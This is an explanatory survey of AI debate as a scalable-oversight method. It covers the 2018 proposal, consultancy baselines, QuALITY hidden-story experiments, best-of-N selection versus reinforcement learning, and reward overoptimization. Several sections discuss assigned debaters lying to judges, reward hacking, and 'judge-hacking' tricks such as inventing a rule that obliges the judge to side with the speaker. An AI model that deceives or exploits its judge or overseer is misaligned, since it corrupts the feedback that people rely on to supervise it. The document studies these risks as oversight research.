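# AI debate experiments with sampled models and with debaters trained by reinforcement learning

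## Debate, consultancy and the two uses of a debate experiment

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its answers. Two language models argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which side is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to give accurate feedback to systems whose work people can no longer easily assess. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way of training models. A debater earns reward for winning, so training makes it more likely to produce winning arguments. In most later experiments, researchers skipped this training. They prompted already trained models to debate and tested whether the judge chose the right answer more often after the debate.

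### One question under two protocols

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) prints the arguments that hired writers produced for two opposing answers to a question about a science fiction story. In the story, an alien ship run by a talking machine carries off a group of humans, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters. The incorrect answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

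The writer defending the first answer quotes the machine begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer quotes the same plea, points out that "masters" is plural, and infers that people who want their captives intact are probably bounty hunters. In rebuttal to the bounty-hunter answer, a writer objects that nobody in the story calls the passengers captives, and quotes the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". In rebuttal to the first answer, a writer objects that it hides the masters' ill intent, since the ship was a trap. The judge picks an answer after reading these arguments. A judge who has not read the story cannot check directly that it contains no bounty hunters, but one quotation would refute the claim, and the opponent does not supply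 one despite having every reason to.

Under consultancy, the judge hears a single speaker, the consultant, who argues for one answer. Suppose that answer is the bounty hunters. The judge hears about the plural "masters" and the concern for undamaged passengers, and sees a few supporting quotations. In most versions the judge may ask questions, but has to think of the right question, and the consultant decides what to quote in reply.

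Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and chose the consultant's side at random, so half of all consultants defended a wrong answer. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply the reward. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this method teaches the model to sound truthful, and a consultant told to defend a wrong answer makes that danger explicit. The baseline is also harsh. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) remark in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that if debate beats random consultancy, the result amounts to finding that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

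Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued for letting the expert choose which side to defend. In Roger's version, the expert justifies its choice, and training rewards it according to how probable the judge then thinks that side is. On new questions, the expert's choice is the final answer. If the expert's best argument for the true answer is more convincing than its best argument for the false one, and the expert knows this, the truth earns more reward, and training pushes even an expert that would rather deceive towards the truth. When the side is assigned at random, this condition is not enough, because the judge sees only one argument and must also know whether it is as convincing as an argument for the truth would have been.

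Roger even describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. In this case, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the persuasiveness of individual arguments varies unpredictably by much more than that difference. A debate compares two such arguments, so it reaches the right answer barely more than half the time. The open consultant has to choose a side before anyone knows how convincing its particular argument will be, so it chooses the side with the higher average, which is always the true one.

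One reply to the post disputes its premise, arguing that convincingness depends on the protocol. A judge listening to a lone speaker might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and might equally accept one that it is irrational, whereas a debate forces the judge to compare them. If c_T does not exceed c_F, an expert trying to deceive the judge succeeds under open consultancy. Another reply, from a researcher who had used random assignment, defends it as a way to measure what supervision adds. Under open consultancy, a judge who simply defers to a model that is right on 90% of questions scores 90%, so the experiment can hardly detect any contribution from supervision. Roger accepted random consultancy as a "debugging baseline" on those terms. Open consultancy remains the fairer comparison for the practical question of whether debate is worth its extra complexity, since nobody would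 deploy an adviser that argues for a randomly assigned answer.

The same reply proposed an open form of debate as the proper counterpart. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both open variants. In their open debate, one debater defends the answer that the model itself prefers, and the opponent gets the other answer. They selected existing transcripts in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer, rather than training a model to choose a side. Roger's argument therefore does not apply to their version, because it depends on the expert learning through training which side is more convincing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, loosened the rules further by having a proposer generate and defend an answer, which a critic may attack or agree with.

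### The game of 2018

In the original game, two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides who wins, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument to its end rather than comparing beaches, climates and prices, and the judge has to assess only the last step.

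Debate depends on what the three authors call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will reach an equilibrium where both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Complexity theory gives a sense of how much such a game could extend what a weak judge can decide. If an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, or reasonably fast, replaces the human, one agent supplying evidence x for H to check can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. An opponent who answers with y extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), a larger class. If the number of alternating turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes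 there are below some very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and so on until the dispute concerns one number, which the judge tests for primality. The range may hold 2ⁿ numbers, but the debate needs only about n rounds. This result assumes optimal play, and the paper presents it as an analogy. Whether real training comes close to optimal play is an empirical question.

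The agents in this game choose what to defend, and the paper has a section headed "No one is forced to lie". Once training is over, the debate can stop after the opening answers, because the purpose of the arguments is to train the model that gives those answers.

The paper's own experiment already departed from this design. Two players saw a handwritten digit and revealed pixels from it, one at a time, to a judge, which was an image classifier trained beforehand and then kept fixed. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in the debate. But the researchers chose in advance which player would be honest and which would lie, and neither player learned, because both were run by a search procedure that tried out moves against the fixed judge.

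### A verdict or a reward

Debate can be used to reach a verdict or to produce a reward. When it is used to reach a verdict, the models argue over a question somebody wants answered, and that person acts on the judge's decision. This does not change the models. When debate is used to produce a reward, the models argue over practice questions during training, the verdict is converted into a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the models' weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the judge votes eight times on each proposed solution. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

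In the first use, a wrong verdict gives someone a wrong answer. In the second, wrong verdicts may do little harm if right answers still earn more reward on average. But they can do a great deal of harm if they follow a pattern, because the debaters learn from every verdict and may find the pattern.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in effect the judge in a consultancy.

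Many experimenters have measured the accuracy of a judge's verdicts when they were interested in using those verdicts as training rewards. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did no training and called their measurements a proxy for debate's value as a training signal. They acknowledged that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged. Elasky and colleagues explicitly assess the judge's verdicts as reward labels but train no model on them. Gould and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that most public work still treats debate as an evaluation protocol. The distinction between evaluating debate and training with it is easily lost in retelling. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* described the debaters in one 2024 experiment as trained to be persuasive, when the researchers had prompted them and selected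 among their sampled arguments.

Each use has its own measure. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Proposer accuracy is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly, regardless of the verdict. For example, a proposer might solve 60 of 100 mathematics problems, and the judge might accept 55 of the 60 right solutions and reject 30 of the 40 wrong ones, for a judge accuracy of 85%. After training, the proposer solves 80, but the critic has learned to criticize every solution persuasively, so the judge accepts only 50 of the 80 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Judge accuracy has fallen to 65%, while proposer accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%. This is worse for someone who relies on the verdicts but better, at least for now, for someone who wants a model that solves problems.

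High judge accuracy can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because today's models are mostly truthful, the judge would score very well without providing any oversight. Proposer accuracy has no meaning in experiments with assigned sides, because the experimenter hands out the answers and deliberately gives one debater a wrong one.

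### Hidden stories and human debaters

To test debate, researchers need debaters who have some advantage over the judge. In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that greater knowledge stands in for greater reasoning ability. The usual material is QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is not enough. Experimenters keep the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, show the debaters the whole story, and let the judge see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the text.

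Hiding the story from the judge creates a clean information gap, but an unusual one. A debater can help simply by quoting the right sentence, and a judge who could read the story might need no debate. The gap also shrinks as the debate goes on. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the test, noted that debaters who argue long enough end up quoting the entire story. In mathematics, coding or logic tasks, the judge usually sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters can help only by making the reasoning easier to check. These tasks are closer to the situation debate was meant for, and success on hidden stories does not guarantee success on them.

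The first studies on QuALITY used people in every role and gave judges limited time with the story instead of hiding it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) allowed 90 seconds. Judges did best when they were given the story and selected quotations but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. One possible explanation was that the two arguments never answered each other, so the follow-up study added rebuttals like those in the alien-ship example and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. The arguments still did not help. When the scoring only mildly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

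Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge and recruited 19 people, among them 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge stated a probability for each answer at every turn, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. This rewarded honest probabilities and slightly penalized delay. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate no longer had an advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants.

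The 2023 result and the earlier ones can both hold because the comparisons differ. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some quotations, while Michael's team tested whether a second speaker helps someone who has only what speakers choose to reveal. It also matters that consultants were assigned sides at random, since a consultant free to choose might have lied far less often. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

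Michael and colleagues also question their 84% judge accuracy. Their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early, in which case the judges succeeded partly because the debaters lied poorly. They saw no way to settle this from the transcripts and concluded that testing it would require putting more optimization pressure on the debaters to see whether such strategies emerged.

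## How best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning change a debater

Michael and colleagues wanted more optimization pressure on debaters, which researchers apply in two main ways. Best-of-N selection samples several arguments from an already trained model and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on the judge's verdicts. Both shift the debater's output towards what the judge rewards. Selection is much easier to set up, which makes it an attractive substitute for RL. How well it substitutes depends on how far each method shifts the output and which arguments each can produce.

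### Selecting the best of N arguments

Suppose a debater has to defend the bounty-hunter answer in the alien-ship story. With best-of-10, the researcher samples ten opening arguments from the same prompt, shows each one to the judge, and records the probability the judge then assigns to the answer. The researcher uses the argument with the highest probability in the debate and discards the other nine. The researcher then starts again with the same model for the next question.

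Picking the most convincing of n samples is equivalent to sampling once from a new distribution. Suppose we rank every argument the model might give from least to most convincing, and define an argument's position u as the fraction of the model's samples that rank below it. All n samples fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 10, the most convincing argument becomes ten times as likely, and the median argument becomes about fifty times less likely. No argument can become more than n times as likely.

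The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor, taken over the arguments that selection keeps. The average of log u over those arguments is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and zero means nothing has changed. The formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.00 − 0.95 = 2.05 nats for n = 20. Doubling n never adds more than 0.7 nats.

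Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a reward that prefers 1. Selection can at most make 1 certain, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that n samples almost never contain a duplicate. Paragraph-long arguments easily meet that condition.

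The derivation also assumes that no two outputs get the same score, which debate experiments can easily violate. Best-of-N needs a judge that gives finely graded scores, because if the judge answers only yes or no, and says yes to half of all arguments, selection has the same ceiling of 0.69 nats, however varied the arguments are.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output scores higher than a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for n = 10 and 95% for n = 20. A judge therefore prefers a best-of-20 argument to an ordinary one nearly every time, although the model's distribution has moved by only two nats.

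### Training on the judge's verdicts

In RL, the debater argues the same question several times, say eight, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of above-average arguments more likely and that of below-average arguments less likely. The updated model generates the next batch of debates, and the cycle repeats for perhaps hundreds of steps. In self-play the opponent learns as well, so an argument that won early may stop winning.

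Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall, this problem has a known ideal solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives argument y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If one argument earns β more reward than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. In this ideal case RL, like best-of-N, only reweights what the original model might have said, but it does so by the size of the reward rather than by rank.

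A judge that performs well in a selection experiment may be a poor source of rewards for RL. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in RL than a less accurate scorer. For example, if a judge gives every true argument 0.51 and every false one 0.50, selection picks a true argument whenever the sample contains one, but a plain RL update barely changes the model because the update is proportional to the difference in reward.

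Direct preference optimization (DPO) lies between selection and RL. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Because Z is the same for all arguments on one question, it cancels when two of them are compared. What remains depends only on how much likelier or less likely each argument has become. The method therefore needs no separate reward model. Researchers sample pairs of outputs from the original model and collect a preference for each pair, from people or, in a debate, from the judge. They then train the model to minimize

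−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the preferred output likelier and the other less likely, and it pushes harder when the model has the pair in the wrong order.

Standard DPO resembles best-of-N because it uses only a fixed set of outputs, ideally sampled from the original model, so its data leave out any argument that the debater would produce only after some training. But DPO also changes the weights, as RL does, so a preference learned on one question can affect the model's arguments on all the others.

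### How far each method travels

The table below gives the distance for several values of n. For a KL divergence K above a few nats, the matching n is approximately e^(K+1).

| Samples per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10 | above 99.99% |
| 1.3 billion | 20 | above 99.99% |
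| 1.4 × 10²² | 50 | above 99.99% |

RL can easily reach the divergences in the lower rows. The divergence of a long text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so if training produces an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token argument diverges by 20 nats. At 0.125 nats per token, it diverges by 50. These figures are illustrative, since the real divergence depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the penalty. The divergence from best-of-N cannot keep growing with length, because it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n for the whole argument.

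*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N and RL on the same task and found RL "far less KL-efficient". Without a KL penalty, the RL runs' KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The largest best-of-N experiment, with n = 60,000, reached a divergence of about 10 nats.

Much of a debater's distance from the original model may have nothing to do with persuading the judge. A debater that drifts from "also" to "moreover" moves away from the original model without becoming more convincing. A distance of 20 nats therefore does not necessarily mean that the debater has become as persuasive as it would be if the best of a billion samples were selected. Gao and colleagues also make this point and advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. They found that the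 score being optimized, which in a debate would be the judge's approval, was a better common scale.

### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring how optimization affects quality normally takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train and validate smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-N or RL, and measured how the gold reward changed.

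In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy; this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at e times that distance, so its decline is gentler. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. They expect the RL curve to be inaccurate very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

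The paper also lists the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selects a sponge. Best-of-100 selects a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 selects a pothole, which has a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Scores on single questions do not follow the smooth average curve, and the gold model can be wrong.

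Two effects combine to produce the rise and fall. The first is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. When both parts are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real, so this noise slows the rise but never causes a fall. The second effect appears when optimization leads to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to this second effect. A debate judge faces a similar danger when a debater uses a kind of argument on which the judge has never been tested.

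Best-of-N and RL looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N to imitate debate training, read this as evidence that RL moves further along a shared curve. They therefore expect the slope of their results to carry over to training, even if the height does not. The 2022 data support a looser version of that reading, because the curves had similar shapes but did not coincide. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later peaked higher than best-of-N. The 2022 experiments also had no second player whose arguments could change what the proxy rewards, and the Arcadia researchers concede that the correspondence is subtle with two players.

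Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and said that the curves might not hold for models that could. This warning applies especially to debate, because a debater's whole task is to persuade the judge.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4 judging the results. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the runs with the loosest constraints often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Both the 2022 RL curve and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted these results well, so the results do not distinguish between the two.

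*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes best-of-N mathematically and shows that, as N grows, true reward can rise and then fall, keep rising, keep falling, or fall at first and then recover. The outcome depends on how the score relates to true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-N with N up to 405. The standard model gave its own selections the highest scores, but an independent gold model rated those selections the lowest. Similarly, a debater's growing success with a judge is weak evidence that the judge is good.

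The most detailed recent test is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which asks how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In its theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the KL divergence. The achievable gain therefore rises with K until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the proxy provides no more useful information, and further optimization risks exploiting its errors. Because the limit depends on log M, a hundred times more feedback raises it only modestly.

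Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached closely followed the predicted curve. So did the reward under exponential tilting, which applies the ideal RL formula to the same pool of responses. This agreement shows that reweighting by rank and reweighting by size of reward have similar effects. Whether training has the same effect remains untested, since tilting can only choose among the 8,192 responses that the original model had already produced. They name policy training as a next step.

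### Rare tricks and shared habits

Best-of-N selection finds only what the original model already says with noticeable probability. For example, a debater might use a persuasive trick in one argument out of 10,000, such as inventing a rule that obliges the judge to side with the speaker. Even if the trick always wins, ten samples contain it with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A researcher who runs best-of-10 on 100 questions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it once. N would have to be about 6,900 for the trick to appear in half of all selections.

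If the researcher trains the debater for 100 steps, each with 64 questions and eight debates per question, there will be 51,200 debates. If the model never changed, the trick would appear about five times, and the chance of its never appearing would be below 1%. But when the trick wins a debate that the debater's other seven attempts mostly lost, the update makes it more likely. If every appearance doubled its frequency, the first would come after about 20 steps on average, the second 10 steps later, and the third 5 steps after that. Within about 40 steps, the trick would appear in almost every batch. Real updates may be weaker than this assumed doubling. If the debater is already winning nearly all its debates, the trick gets no more reward than its other arguments and may never become more common.

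A debater that now uses the trick every time, but has not changed in any other way, is only log 10,000 = 9.2 nats from the original, which is less than the distance of best-of-60,000. A complete change in behaviour can therefore produce a small distance in nats, while harmless changes in wording can produce a large one.

RL can also build a trick in stages. Suppose the trick has two parts, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the first part earns some extra reward on its own. The original model would produce both together once in a million arguments, so 51,200 samples would probably contain no example. Training can first make the first part common, which gives the second part thousands of chances to appear alongside it. Best-of-N can't do this because every sample comes from the original model.

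Selection also works on each question separately, whereas RL can teach the debater a habit that helps on every question. Suppose an emphatic last sentence raises the judge's confidence by two percentage points whatever the topic. Among ten arguments about the alien ship, the choice of quotations may move the judge's confidence by twenty points, so the winner is usually the argument with the best quotation, whether or not it ends emphatically. That choice has no effect on the next selection. In RL, the good quotation helps only with this story, while the emphatic ending is rewarded slightly in every batch. Over many updates these small rewards add up, and the debater may end every argument that way.

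Such a habit could be good, like checking a quotation before using it. It could also be what the Arcadia researchers call "universal judge-hacking", a single way of exploiting the judge that works everywhere. They say they cannot study this with their nested tree of selected arguments. It is a practical concern because critics trained in debate have learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions in the same harsh terms.

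### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

The rare-trick example assumes that the original model could already produce the trick. If RL only makes existing behaviour more frequent, a large enough sample from the original debater would contain everything a trained one might say. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL is limited in this way, mostly using mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer and supply the reward. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

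The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL-trained models beat their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily declined.

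The researchers concluded that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrows the range of problems they can solve at all. As further evidence, they showed that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

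The number of samples needed to match RL varies greatly between tasks. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote programs that draw pictures, and RL raised the best-of-N score at every N. The researchers estimated that an early checkpoint would need between a million and a hundred million samples to match later ones, whereas hundreds are enough in mathematics. They extrapolated this estimate from a fitted line, so the exact number is uncertain, but sampling on that scale would be impractical.

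A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on problems that the model already often solved could produce larger declines. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

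The latest papers still disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities, though less than their titles suggest. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL without outside exploration mainly reweights what the base model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that training on arithmetic changes the final output distribution but leaves the model's internal representations of its errors largely unchanged. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), a review, describes a conditional consensus that RL sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. RL has no reward to learn from on problems the base model never solves.

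The sharpening view is more convenient for debate research because, if hundreds of samples per question contain whatever a trained debater would argue, researchers can look for dangerous arguments without training anything. They cannot do this if it takes a million samples. Even if sharpening fully explained the effects of training, selection would not be equivalent to it. The emphatic ending would already have been among the original model's outputs, but a researcher would still have to notice that this ending, out of everything in the sample, was the one that training would spread to every question. The RLVR experiments also reward answers against a fixed standard, whereas the opponent in self-play keeps changing, so the arguments that win late in training may not be those that would have beaten the original opponent.

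## Judge accuracy with prompted and selected debaters who are assigned a side

Best-of-N selection was first tested at scale in debate in 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about stories the judges couldn't see. They used selection to make some debaters more persuasive, and found that judges then reached the right answer more often. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine tasks later that year and found a weaker effect. In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend and didn't change any debater's weights in their main tests. Newer models have since replaced all the debaters and judges used in these experiments. Later sections cover training on the same reading task and the prompted critics of 2026.

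### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the science fiction stories in QuALITY. They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of the annotators with limited time answered correctly. The two debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, over three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round. Software marked every quotation as verified or unverified. A consultant had 300 words per round, so judges read about the same amount in consultancy as in debate.

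The team started from four models, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, and strengthened them in two ways. One was best-of-N, which sampled up to 32 candidate arguments and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, scored each candidate by the probability it then gave to the debater's answer. Both sides wrote at the same time, so the scorer saw a stock sentence instead of the opponent's real argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In one example, the debater has to argue that a narrator does not regard a con man called Gorb as a hero. The candidate that quotes the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" scores 99.98%, and another scores 95%. Almost any argument looks convincing next to the stock sentence, so the scorer often had to choose between candidates that all scored high.

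In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that could read the story wrote several critiques of a draft argument, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its draft. This worked less well than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. It also made debaters more likely to concede, because a debater sometimes cannot act on an honest critique of a wrong answer.

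Combining models and methods gave twenty debaters, which met in a tournament. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides in between, so that neither gained from holding the easier answers. From the win rates the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

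The rating scale sets Claude 2.1 without selection at 0. Averaged over three judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, so it should beat Claude 2.1 without selection in 69% of debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60.

A debater's rating shows how often it persuades the judge, whether or not it is right, and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. To measure judge accuracy, the team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. This made the two sides equally skilled, so a judge could not do well merely because the better debater was assigned the true answer.

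### Accuracy with one speaker and with two

The main results are for GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants using best-of-16 sampling. The first three rows of the table give results for judges who could not read the story.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% (from the original dataset) |

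The model judge's 48% accuracy is no better than chance. Debate closed most of the gap between that and accuracy with access to the story. Claude 2.1 gained only a little from debate as a judge, however, and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no clear benefit.

In the human experiments, 21 paid judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. Judges had a fair sense of when they were right. In debates where they could not ask questions, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

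Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy equals the one that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters, which disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them. Better prompts probably explain much of why the lead returned. Selection may also have helped, but debate already beat consultancy in a pilot that Khan and colleagues ran with GPT-4 and no selection. The team spent weeks on the prompts, largely to stop models from conceding when they had to defend a wrong answer.

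The researchers read every transcript that had misled a human judge. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the true answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Better debaters could choose better quotations, but a more skilful consultant would make the key evidence even harder to get.

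### Why selection favoured the true answer

Judge accuracy rose with debater rating, and Khan and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate judges.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise in judge accuracy under debate came from selection, because the choice of model mattered more than any technique applied to it. GPT-4-Turbo debaters mostly ranked at the top and GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters at the bottom. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model without selection in 77% of debates. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its best-of-4 version in only 53%, and best-of-32 brought no further improvement, though the researchers also raised the sampling temperature for that version, which may have made it worse.

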